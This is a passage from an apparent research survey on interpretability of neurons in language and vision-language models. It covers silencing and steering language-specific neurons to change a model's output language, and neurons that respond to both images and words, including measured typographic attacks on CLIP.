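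$$\text{importance of shared neurons} = \frac{\Delta\text{PPL}_{shared}\,/\,N_{shared}}{\Delta\text{PPL}_{exclusive}\,/\,N_{exclusive}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{PPL}$ is the rise in perplexity and $N$ the number of neurons in each group. The value tended to grow from one generation of a model family to the next. If newer models rely more on shared neurons, silencing a language's neurons will cause wider damage in those models when the selection rule includes some shared ones. However, the label "exclusive" is loose because it covers every neuron that is not important in all six languages, so a neuron that matters in five still counts as exclusive to each of them.

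As more neurons are silenced, damage to the target language levels off, but damage to other languages can keep growing. In Mistral-7B, silencing 0.5% of the neurons for Chinese raised the Chinese NLL by 6.09 nats, 2% raised it by 8.58 and 5% by about 9.0. In SmolLM3-3B, the distribution-aware method's selectivity ratio fell from 146 to 69 as the selection grew from 3,885 to 12,444 neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that silencing more than about 12,500 neurons sometimes harmed other programming languages more than the intended one.

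The damage also depends on the layer. When Zhao and colleagues silenced language-specific neurons in Vicuna's early layers, accuracy on a reading test fell by 7.9 points in languages other than English and only 0.5 in English. Silencing them in the middle layers lowered accuracy by 15.3 points in the other languages and 15.9 in English. Mistral showed the same contrast on a smaller scale, with English losing 0.9 points in the early layers and 3.9 in the middle ones. This pattern would be expected if languages shared a middle stage of processing.

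The evidence on model size is weaker. On-target damage grew with size across Armstrong and colleagues' three models, but the models came from three companies and had different training data. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B make a better comparison because they belong to one family. The distribution-aware study found almost the same damage to English in both (1.47 and 1.49 nats) and little collateral damage in either. Tang and colleagues observed that neurons in larger models tend to belong to one language, yet the judged answers from their largest LLaMA-2 model showed a lot of spillover.

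Comparisons between sets are hardest when removing one set breaks the model, because any ability would then seem to depend on that set. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), which compares language models with human brain activity, removing the parameters that all languages share made perplexity extremely high. The study suggests removing units in increasing amounts and comparing different sets that cause the same overall loss. On arithmetic, for example, this would show whether code neurons matter more than other neurons whose removal makes the model equally bad at predicting text.

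## Changing the output language through neurons

Steering a language's neurons is often enough to make a model write in that language when the prompt doesn't specify one. When the prompt already names the language, steering adds little on average and often makes the text worse.

### Four ways to change a neuron

Researchers usually steer the neurons that LAPE or average precision selects for a language, and they base the change on each neuron's typical value in that language. Suppose a French neuron has an average gate value of 2.0 on French text. The table shows what four kinds of change do to it on three tokens of an English prompt:

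| Gate value before | Replace with French average | Add French average | Multiply by 2 | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Replacement gives the neuron the same value on every token, and on the third token this value is lower than the original. Addition keeps the differences between tokens but can push the neuron well past its normal range. Multiplication barely changes a neuron that is near zero, so it can't activate French neurons during an English prompt. Researchers mostly multiply by zero, to switch off the neurons of the language they want the model to stop using, and many also activate the neurons of the new language.

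The studies that use LAPE change only the gate value. The second value still comes from the current token and can weaken or reverse the effect of that change.

### Prompts that leave the language open

In the simplest test, Kojima and colleagues gave each model only the marker that opens a text and had it write 100 passages, sampling words in proportion to their probability. As the model wrote, they replaced the outputs of the 2,000 neurons selected for a language with each neuron's median output on text in that language. A classifier then identified the language of each passage. The table shows the percentage of passages in the intended language, averaged over six languages. XGLM is a multilingual model from Meta.

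| Model | No change | 1,000 neurons with highest average precision | 1,000 with lowest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

In BLOOM, the neurons with the lowest scores, whose output drops on the target language, matter as much as the others. Intervening on only these neurons raised the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 89%, while intervening on only the highest-scoring neurons lowered it to 1%. Intervention had much less effect on the English-dominated LLaMA-2, where the share of French texts rose from 2% to 7% and the share of Chinese texts from 0% to 50%.

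Changing more neurons helps only up to a point. In XGLM, the share of Spanish texts rose until Kojima and colleagues were changing somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons from each end of the ranking. Beyond that, the text got worse and eventually became incoherent. Even at the standard setting, their printed Spanish example is a repeating list of South American countries.

LLaMA-2 70B often answers foreign-language questions in English. To correct this, Tang and colleagues raised the LAPE neurons for the question's language to their average activation on that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian, from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese, and from 70% to 96% on average over six languages.

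The average score GPT-4 gave for the content of the answers changed much less, from 3.79 to 3.95 out of 10. Only the gain for Spanish (0.51 points) is clearly larger than the changes caused by silencing random neurons in the same test. Indonesian gained 0.12 points although most of its answers had changed language, so GPT-4 probably gave little weight to the language of an answer. In a single example, Tang and colleagues also switched off the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones during a Spanish question about time management, and the model replied in fluent Chinese apart from its first word, "Time".

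Gurgurov and colleagues supplied the measurement for 21 languages in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They asked six short questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each language and tried to force an answer in each of the others. These are the success rates when they changed the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores:

| Change to the target language's neurons | Target neurons only | Source neurons also switched off |
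|---|---|---|
| Replace with the average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the average | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Add the difference from the other languages' average | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Switching off the source language's neurons raised every method's success rate by about 10 to 14 points. Adding to neuron activations worked better than replacing them. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute this to addition preserving more of what the model had computed about the question. With 1% of neurons instead of 5%, the best method succeeded 42.3% of the time. The model was easy to force into Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, but not into languages that were probably rare in its training data. The rate for each language pair is based on only six answers, so the overall rates are more reliable than those for particular pairs.

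For English, neurons that switch a model's output into the language can fail to switch it out. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested switches between English and six other languages. It set the original language's neurons to their average on other languages, and the new language's neurons to their average on the new language. With LAPE's 61 English neurons, switches into English succeeded 97% of the time and switches out of English 1% of the time. English neurons with negative average gate values on English text worked in both directions, succeeding 75% of the time out of English and 71% into it. A subset of 68 of them, chosen to match the number of English neurons with positive averages, still succeeded 76% of the time out of English, compared with 15% for the positive ones.

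This fits the idea that the negative neurons mark departures from English. A researcher who steered only with neurons often active on English would conclude that English can't be switched off.

### How far to push

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, compared several values for the same LAPE neurons, using 18 languages and models from the Qwen, Gemma and SeaLLMs families. Their score, the Language Steering Shift (LSS), uses facts whose answers are written differently in each language, such as the English and Chinese names for Ireland. It compares the model's probabilities for the two versions:

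$$\delta = \ln p(\text{answer}_{\text{target}}) - \ln p(\text{answer}_{\text{source}})$$

LSS is the share of facts for which steering raises $\delta$. The two best values were each neuron's highest average over a sentence and its median over sentences, both computed on text in the target language. They scored 92% and 91%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Values taken from the sentence being processed did worse. When the sentence was Indonesian and the target was Tamil, setting the Tamil neurons to their own maximum in that sentence scored about 1% in two of the three models tested, because Tamil neurons do not reach large values in Indonesian text.

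A score near 100% can reflect very small shifts. If $\delta$ moves from −10 to −9.9, the fact counts as a success, but the model would still almost always give the original answer. Silencing the English neurons by setting them to zero while the models read Indonesian also scored between 84% and 100% for a shift *towards* English.

This is probably because a gated neuron's gate value is usually slightly negative on text outside its language, so setting it to zero raises it instead of turning the neuron off. Replacing the neurons' values with their 10th-percentile value scored only 10% to 18% on average. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) also argue against using zero, after finding that some test scores hardly changed with neurons at zero but fell sharply with neurons at the 10th percentile.

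Gurgurov and colleagues suppressed the neurons for one widely used language after another while asking models questions in English. Setting the neurons to zero did not have the effect they wanted, so they used −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. With its English neurons suppressed, Llama switched to Spanish and French and occasionally Russian. As they suppressed more languages, it moved on to Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Thai. The researchers describe this as a "fallback" order. But the Swish activation function never returns a value below about −0.28, so a neuron could not produce −1. Setting it to −1 reverses its usual contribution instead of removing it, and this reversal may partly explain the order.

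Strong interventions can also damage the model's information about the prompt. According to *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026), most methods therefore restrict the change to a few layers, a few neurons or a short distance. Interventions probably work best late in the network, where the model determines most output languages. In Gemma 2 2B, Rahmanisa and colleagues got the highest steering scores from layer 19 of 26 and the lowest from layer 10.

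### Prompts that name the language

People who want an answer in German usually ask for one. Two of the studies compared translation from English with and without the target language in the prompt. The scores are BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The LLaMA-2 rows are from Kojima and colleagues, and the others are from Rahmanisa and colleagues:

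| Model and target language | Not named, no steering | Not named, steered | Named, no steering | Named, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, German | 2.6 | 17.7 | 32.8 | 24.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Japanese | 0.3 | 10.4 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, French | 0.6 | 4.5 | 41.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Portuguese | 1.3 | 25.3 | 36.5 | 35.5 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 0.3 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |

In all five rows, the best translation came from naming the target language in the prompt and not steering. These rows are typical. Across 16 target languages and six models, Rahmanisa and colleagues found that steering raised BLEU in about 80 of 96 cases when the prompt did not name the target language, but in only 30 when it did.

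Activating neurons also rarely changes the output language when the prompt names one. When the prompt asked LLaMA-2 7B for German, activating another language's neurons changed the language of at most 3% of translations. Kojima and colleagues suggest that the instruction itself activates the German neurons, which cancels the effect of the others. The exception was when the prompt asked for Japanese and the Chinese neurons were activated, which produced Chinese 96% of the time. Chinese and Japanese share more neurons in this model than other pairs of languages do.

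Instructions don't always work, though, and models sometimes answer in a language the user didn't want, which researchers call language confusion. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested neuron steering as a remedy in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* They used four instruction-tuned models and had them answer general questions and summarise news in six languages. Every prompt named the output language. Following Kojima and colleagues, they set 2,000 neurons per language to their median values.

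Xie and colleagues report that steering reduced wrong-language output by 0.83% on average and raised ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, by 0.1%. The simple average of the 48 changes in their main results is a fall of 2.5 percentage points, but two cases account for most of that fall. With steering, BLOOMZ's rate of wrong-language output fell from 72% to 25% when answering Japanese questions and from 85% to 46% when writing Japanese summaries. Without those two cases, the average fall is 0.8 points. Wrong-language output fell in 29 of the 48 cases, rose in 13 and stayed the same in six.

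Steering had almost nothing to fix in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already wrote in the correct language at least 99% of the time for Spanish, French, Hindi and Indonesian. When asked for summaries in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi, Llama2-Chat 7B wrote all of them in the wrong language without steering, and steering corrected at most 2%.

Xie and colleagues traced these failures to how the models ranked candidates for the next token. Steering usually raised the rank of target-language tokens without putting one first, and their models always chose the top-ranked token. Suppose the best English token leads the best Chinese token by 4 points in the model's raw scores. Between those two, the Chinese token has a probability of 1.8%. If steering adds 3 points to the Chinese token, its probability rises to 27%, but the model still writes English. If English had led by 2 points, the same increase would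 have switched the output to Chinese.

This arithmetic helps explain why the same intervention can have a large effect in one study and little in another. An open prompt leaves the languages closer together, so a modest push can change the output language. A clear instruction usually puts the right language ahead already, and in the remaining cases the wrong language is so far ahead that a modest push may not be enough.

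Whether a model is instruction-tuned seems to matter less for steering than whether the prompt specifies an output language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests two instruction-tuned models on 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and steering worked well in both settings where the prompt didn't say which language to use. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the target language and how relevant it is, so answers that are always in the right language but only half as relevant as possible score 67. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering LAPE neurons scored 80.1 on average, against about 67 for a written instruction such as "Respond in German".

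That comparison favours steering in one respect, because the researchers report each steering method at its best settings. The average also obscures large differences between languages. Steering with neurons scored higher than the English-language instruction for German (96.5 against 70.6) and Hindi (93.2 against 52.5), but much lower for Georgian (27.4 against 80.3), Maltese (20.8 against 68.7) and Swahili (52.7 against 83.8). Steering therefore did worst for several of the languages that need the most help. *CLaS-Bench* measures steering as a substitute for an instruction, while Xie and colleagues measured what it adds to one.

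### Confusion in the middle of an answer

Most steering studies assign one language to a whole answer, so they miss a common kind of language confusion. *OLA* (2026), a study of prompts that mix Korean and English, describes answers that start in the right language and then slip into another, sometimes Chinese or a Cyrillic script that appears nowhere in the prompt. These slips often preserve the meaning. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measures the working and the final answer separately.

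When a model makes this kind of slip, the right word is often among its top candidates. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B text chosen to provoke confusion and examined the points where its candidates included a token from another language. The wrong-language token ranked first 56.7% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time. The method blocks tokens from unwanted languages as the model writes, without changing its internal activations. *TLPO* (2026) lists other remedies, including editing the neurons involved at these points, training on examples in several languages, and training that penalises mixed-language answers. It warns that penalising a whole answer for one foreign word can also discourage the correct information in it.

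### Gains within a language, losses across languages

A model that switches language on demand might still be no better at using that language. Rahmanisa and colleagues tested this on regional knowledge (Include-lite) and two kinds of commonsense reasoning (XWinograd and XCOPA), using each neuron's highest sentence average. The table shows the average change in accuracy over their six models, in percentage points:

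| Test | Neurons of the test's own language | Neurons of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| XWinograd | +0.2 | −5.5 |
| XCOPA | −0.1 | −3.3 |

Activating a language's own neurons did little harm and occasionally helped, by up to 10 points in single cases. Activating another language's neurons usually hurt, though related languages such as Indonesian and Malay sometimes helped each other. The gains may be small because the input language's neurons are already close to their typical values.

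Gurgurov and colleagues are more optimistic. Activating the target language's neurons typically improved results in translation, question answering, reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI). Activating the neurons of languages in the same family often helped too. The gains were largest for Hindi and Urdu, which benefited from almost any language's neurons. The researchers suggest that those neurons have several functions.

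The starting scores suggest a simpler explanation. XNLI has three options, so guessing gives 33%, but Llama-3.1-8B started at 13% on Urdu and 29% on Hindi. A score far below guessing usually means that the model isn't producing a valid answer, in which case almost any disturbance could help. Mistral-Nemo started at about 33% in every language, no better than guessing.

Mondal and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on XNLI and question answering (XQuAD) in English. They then tested the models in Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese while setting the target language's neurons to various typical values. Setting the neurons selected by LAPE to their average lowered Llama's XNLI accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, but raised it from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. On XQuAD, the same change cut the share of exactly correct Chinese answers from 56%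 to 10%. Selecting neurons a different way raised it to 61% instead, so the effect depended heavily on which neurons were changed. Training only the selected neurons brought no consistent benefit either.

Mondal and colleagues infer that the neurons also carry information the task needs, and that replacing their values destroys it. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute their better results to adding values instead of replacing them, using a wider range of languages, and not training on a task. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study isolates the reason. A direct test would apply addition and replacement to the same trained model on the same questions.

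Some gains may also come simply from the model answering in the expected language more often. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) made Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B by increasing the activity of that language's neurons and reducing that of the English ones, and reports better translation, question answering, inference and summaries in both languages. If the unsteered model sometimes answered Hindi questions in English, automatic scoring against Hindi references would give those answers lower scores even when they were correct. Reporting separate scores for questions the unsteered model already answered in Hindi would show how much of the improvement comes from a better command of the language.

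### Why a switch in language is weak evidence

Like silencing, steering changes a whole set of neurons at once, so a successful switch of output language doesn't show which of them matter. A few might cause most of the effect. Changing 5% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would affect about 23,000 if every language were included. A single language has roughly 1,500 to 5,700, except English, which has 151.

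Once the model has written two or three French words, it tends to continue in French without further intervention, because the text so far is partly French. An intervention that changes only the first few tokens can therefore look like complete control of the output language. Researchers could check for this by steering only the first few tokens, then letting the model continue normally.

The effect also doesn't require language-specific neurons. *CLaS-Bench* got its best average, 84.5, by adding the difference between two languages' average vectors to the residual stream, without selecting any neurons. LAPE neurons may be a convenient way to produce part of that shift rather than the place where the model stores its choice of language.

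Text can be classified as the target language and still be useless. When Kojima and colleagues activated the German neurons in XGLM during translation, the share of output classified as German rose from 0% to 38%, but the BLEU score stayed at 0.0. The model tended to write the word "Deutsch".

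## Neurons that respond to both pictures and words

Researchers call a neuron multimodal if it responds to both pictures and words, such as photographs of spiders and the word *spider*, but the term covers two cases. A network that processes only images can learn to recognise a written word as a shape in the picture. A language model receives the word and the photograph in different forms, as text tokens and visual tokens.

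### Words inside images

The best-known neurons that respond to both pictures and words are in CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI announced in early 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together to match pictures with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image encoder, mostly in a mid-sized version called RN50x4. This encoder is a convolutional network, not a transformer, and each of its neurons is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image.

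Neuron 244 in the penultimate layer responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the comic-book character, and to the written word "spider". A neuron in an older image classifier responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

The text in this study always appears inside an image, so the image encoder has to read it from the pixels. Goh and colleagues did not analyse CLIP's text encoder in the same way, because the two encoders are trained to match and agreement between them is expected.

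Two members of the team noticed the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the images that activated each neuron most. The team also used feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels to maximize a neuron's activation, and tested which images of English words activated each neuron. In a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer, they judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6%.

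For a few neurons, they also labelled hundreds of images across the whole range of activations. One neuron tied to part of Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names. At medium activations, which are much more common, it responded mainly to people's ethnicity. Describing the neuron from its strongest examples alone would have been misleading.

Some of the polysemantic neurons seem to mix concepts because the concepts' names are spelled alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* calls such concepts "conjoined" and suggests that they first overlap superficially, then spread to other kinds of images. This is plausible for an encoder that processes words as shapes, although the researchers could not rule out coincidence.

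The encoder also shares some neurons across languages. A "positivity" neuron responds to images of the words *Thank you*, *Merci*, *Danke* and *Gracias*, although OpenAI had filtered CLIP's training data to be English. The team found no case where the encoder linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Arabic or Chinese writing activated only the neurons for the corresponding parts of the world.

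### Labelling errors

Because these neurons respond to words as well as objects, writing on an image can change what CLIP recognises in it. OpenAI describes a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels on real objects can cause similar errors.

Goh and colleagues measured these errors, which they call typographic attacks, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They printed the same text in eight places on each photograph, changing about 7% to 8% of its pixels:

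| Text on the photograph | Intended wrong label | Photographs that received it |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

They found three of these texts by looking for neurons that respond to both an object and a word, and found "shark" by trying short class names without looking at any neuron. The attacks therefore show that CLIP relies heavily on written words, but not that any single neuron causes the errors. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) tests newer models for the same weakness, using pictures such as a backpack labelled "umbrella".

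### Image neurons in a text-only model

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied an extreme case of a language model connecting images with text. They combined GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, with an image encoder trained without any text. A single layer linked the two by converting each of an image's 196 patches into a vector of the length GPT-J uses. Training on captions adjusted only this layer, so GPT-J's own neurons were never trained on images.

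To find the neurons that contribute to a caption, the researchers took the first noun in it, such as "horse", and gave each neuron an attribution score:

$$g = z\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

$z$ is the neuron's value on an image patch before the activation function, and $y$ is the model's raw score for the noun. The derivative measures how fast $y$ changes as $z$ changes. If $z$ is 2 and $y$ rises by 0.005 for each unit of $z$, the neuron scores 0.01, which is roughly how much $y$ would fall if $z$ were zero. The estimate is crude, but a single backward pass computes it for every neuron.

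Next, they passed each neuron's output weights through GPT-J's final prediction step to see which words the neuron makes more likely. A neuron in layer 14 that is active on image patches showing horses promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". They compared these words with the images using CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a text fits a picture. The words scored 23.4, close to the 23.6 of GPT-J's own captions, while words from neurons matched with the wrong images scored 21.7. The comparison excludes about half of the high-scoring neurons, which did not yield recognisable words.

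The match between image and words is loose for individual neurons. For one photograph, the five highest-scoring neurons promoted words about animals, birds, aircraft, boats and insects. Another neuron, which promotes fragments such as "lihood", was among the top scorers for five of the seven photographs that the researchers list in detail, so it probably contributes to captions in general. To test selectivity, the researchers took the neurons that scored high most often for each of ten image categories. These neurons were more active on new images from their own category than on images from the others.

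The ablation test silenced neurons in order of their scores. Silencing the top 6,400, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while silencing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The scores therefore identify neurons that matter for the noun, but the test doesn't show that they matter only for images. The same neurons probably also help GPT-J write "horse" in an ordinary story, since it learned from text alone, and silencing them there would then do similar damage. In this study, "multimodal" means that a neuron responds to a picture and promotes a related word. The experiments did not test whether it also responds when the model reads that word.

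Schwettmann and colleagues also conclude that the conversion into words happens inside the language model. They compared each image vector with GPT-J's token embeddings and found that the nearest tokens fitted the picture no better than the nearest tokens to random vectors. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reach a different conclusion for other models that attach an image encoder to a language model. They computed a vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" from text, then adjusted an image until its representation pointed the same way. For a variety of concepts, pictures and text were meaningfully aligned in the first layer. Both results could hold even for one model, because a vector can point towards the concept of Jupiter without being close to the embedding of any particular word.

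Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, extended the search to LLaVA and another vision-language model, InstructBLIP. They scored each neuron's contribution to a word by multiplying its activation on the last token before the word by how strongly its output weights favour the word. The neurons they found were mostly in the higher layers, whereas the top-scoring neurons in GPT-J were mostly in layers 5 to 10 of 28. This is partly because their score counts only how much a neuron directly promotes the word, while the gradient used in the GPT-J scores also includes effects that pass through later layers.

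### Sorting LLaVA's neurons

Xu and colleagues carried out a much broader survey. They recorded all 352,256 neurons of LLaVA 1.5 7B (32 layers of 11,008) on about 23,000 images, each with a detailed description from LLaVA's training data. For each neuron, they kept the 50 image-text pairs that produced its highest activations and sorted them with two thresholds:

| | More than two text tokens above 3 | Two or fewer |
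|---|---|---|
| **More than four visual tokens above 2** | multimodal | visual |
| **Four or fewer** | text | unknown |

The thresholds appear to be on a scale where each neuron's maximum is 10. On that scale, five moderately active patches out of 576 are enough to count as a response to the picture. The text rule favours long words that split into several tokens. LLaVA splits "doughnuts" into four, so one mention can meet the requirement, while a single-token word would have to appear three times.

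The shares of the four types among a neuron's 50 pairs serve as its probabilities of being visual, text, multimodal or unknown. For example, a neuron with 20 visual pairs, 5 text pairs, 15 multimodal pairs and 10 unknown ones is 40% visual and 30% multimodal. Xu and colleagues repeated the survey on InternVL 2.5 8B, which has 458,752 neurons. These are the shares of neurons with a probability above 80% for one type:

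| Type | LLaVA 1.5 7B | InternVL 2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |

In both models, about 69% of neurons don't pass this mark for any type, so most neurons respond differently from one pair to another. When Xu and colleagues assigned every neuron to its most probable type, text was the largest group in LLaVA and the other three were about equal. InternVL had many more visual neurons and fewer text neurons than LLaVA, which they attribute to its heavier training on images and video. In both models, the clearest multimodal neurons were most common in the late layers, and the clearest visual and text neurons in the early and middle layers.

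Neurons labelled "unknown" are only weakly active by these thresholds, but they can still contribute to the model's performance. Removing the 14.6% of LLaVA's neurons most likely to be unknown lowered accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.3%.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a short description can predict what a neuron does. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote a description from five of the neuron's 20 strongest pairs. The researchers then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on five more of those pairs. An image-segmentation model marked the patches that fit the description, and GPT-4o predicted the values for text tokens. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over 800 neurons of each type:

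| Type | LLaVA, strongest pairs | LLaVA, random pairs | InternVL, strongest pairs | InternVL, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in activations. For LLaVA's multimodal neurons, descriptions based on five random pairs scored three quarters as high as descriptions based on the strongest pairs. Either the neurons respond to more than a single sentence can express, or the method is too coarse to capture what they do. Either way, the scores only weakly support the labels the descriptions give to individual neurons.

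### Doughnuts, carrots and brackets

Most of the multimodal neurons that Xu and colleagues examined seemed to respond to the same thing in pictures and words. One was active on image patches showing doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts" in the description. Others responded to ties, or to aeroplanes and airports. Another was active on patches showing zebras and on the words "walking", "running" and "standing", so the shared content could also be an action or a state.

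Other neurons responded to a mix of things. One multimodal neuron responded strongly to doughnuts and carrots. A visual neuron responded to people in some images and to brackets in others. A text neuron was active on openings such as "There are" and "The table", and on the words "laptop", "monitor" and "mouse". Xu and colleagues note that "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or the single concept of aviation. Doughnuts and carrots could likewise count as food, but people and brackets share no obvious category.

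These examples are hand-picked, and the survey gives no count of polysemantic neurons. The researchers also looked only at the 50 pairs that activated each neuron most strongly, so they would have missed concepts that activate it more weakly.

### Why matching captions mislead

In all 23,000 pairs, the text describes the picture. So if a neuron responds to doughnut patches, the pairs that activate it most will also have text about doughnuts, regardless of how it responds to words. If it responds to any word in that text, it will probably look aligned.

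This could happen without a shared concept in two ways. The neuron might respond to doughnut patches and, separately, to the word "plate", which often appears in descriptions of doughnuts. Or it might respond only to information from the picture, which attention copies into the text tokens that follow. The neuron would then be active on the words because of the doughnuts in the image.

Researchers could separate these cases by pairing images with unrelated text. The table shows where three imaginary neurons would be active:

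| What the neuron responds to | Doughnut picture, text about doughnuts on a plate | Doughnut picture, text about an invoice | Harbour picture, text about doughnuts | Harbour picture, text about a plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnuts in either form | picture and text | picture | text | – |
| Doughnut pictures, including traces in later tokens | picture and text | picture and text | – | – |
| Doughnut pictures, and the word "plate" | picture and text | picture | – | text |

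Xu and colleagues' method would label all three neurons multimodal, since it uses only pairs like those in the first column. Only the first neuron responds to the concept in both pictures and words. The third is polysemantic, but its strongest examples would make it look like a doughnut neuron.

Mismatched pairs also have a drawback, because the contradiction can disturb the model. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) gave models images with contradictory captions and asked for the content of either the image or the caption. Almost all the models were less accurate than when they received only the image or only the caption. A good neuron test would therefore also include each picture without text about it and each text without a picture.

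### Tests with separate inputs

In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models about the same person or object in three ways. One question gave only the name, another showed a picture and referred to "the person in the image", and the third gave both the name and the picture. They used Pan and colleagues' contribution score to list the highest-scoring neurons for each version of the question.

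In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the text-only list and the picture list was 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The list for the combined version had an overlap of about 0.93 with the picture list. Fu and colleagues conclude that the model stores knowledge about an entity in separate pathways for text and images. This would explain why, after they edited a stored fact using questions with pictures, models often gave the old answer to questions in text alone.

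The neuron lists are weaker evidence than they look, because every question except the text-only one included a picture. Visual tokens could change which neurons are active, whatever the picture shows. Asking the named question alongside an unrelated picture would test this. If the resulting list resembled the picture list, the original difference between the lists would reflect the presence of an image rather than separate knowledge about the entity.

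*Same Task, Different Circuits* reports a similar split in Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers gave each model the same content as a picture or as text. In one task, the model had to count the objects of one kind in a generated image or in a list of object names. For each version, the researchers searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads that reproduces most of the model's performance. They then measured the overlap between the two sets on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

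The overlap was close to zero for the parts that process the picture or list, 0.12 for those that process the question, and 0.38 for those that produce the answer. Exchanging the picture or list parts between the two sets caused a large loss of performance, but exchanging the question or answer parts caused little. Different neurons can therefore do equivalent work, and a low overlap doesn't rule out a shared way of solving the task.

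The most complete test uses sound instead of pictures. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied three models that accept audio. They gave each model recordings, such as an angry voice, and in separate runs gave it only a sentence, such as "The speaker feels angry." The concepts they tested were emotions, animal sounds, the speaker's gender and eight spoken languages. In the audio runs, the question came after the recording, so its words could not affect the activations on the audio tokens.

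For each label, they scored a neuron by subtracting its average activation on the other labels from its average on that label. A neuron that averages 3 on angry voices and 1 on the other emotions scores 2 for "angry". They ranked neurons by this score separately for audio and text and took the top 100 or 200 from each ranking. They then compared the audio and text lists, both for matching labels and for mismatched ones, such as angry voices and text about sadness.

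Matching lists shared more neurons than mismatched ones for emotions, animal sounds and spoken languages in all three models, and all nine differences were statistically significant. Gender has only two labels, too few for the significance test, but the Jaccard overlap between matching lists was 1.35 to 2.77 times that between mismatched ones. The pattern barely appeared in whole activation vectors, where whether the labels matched explained less than 10% of the variation in similarity, compared with 9% to 92% of the variation in neuron overlap.

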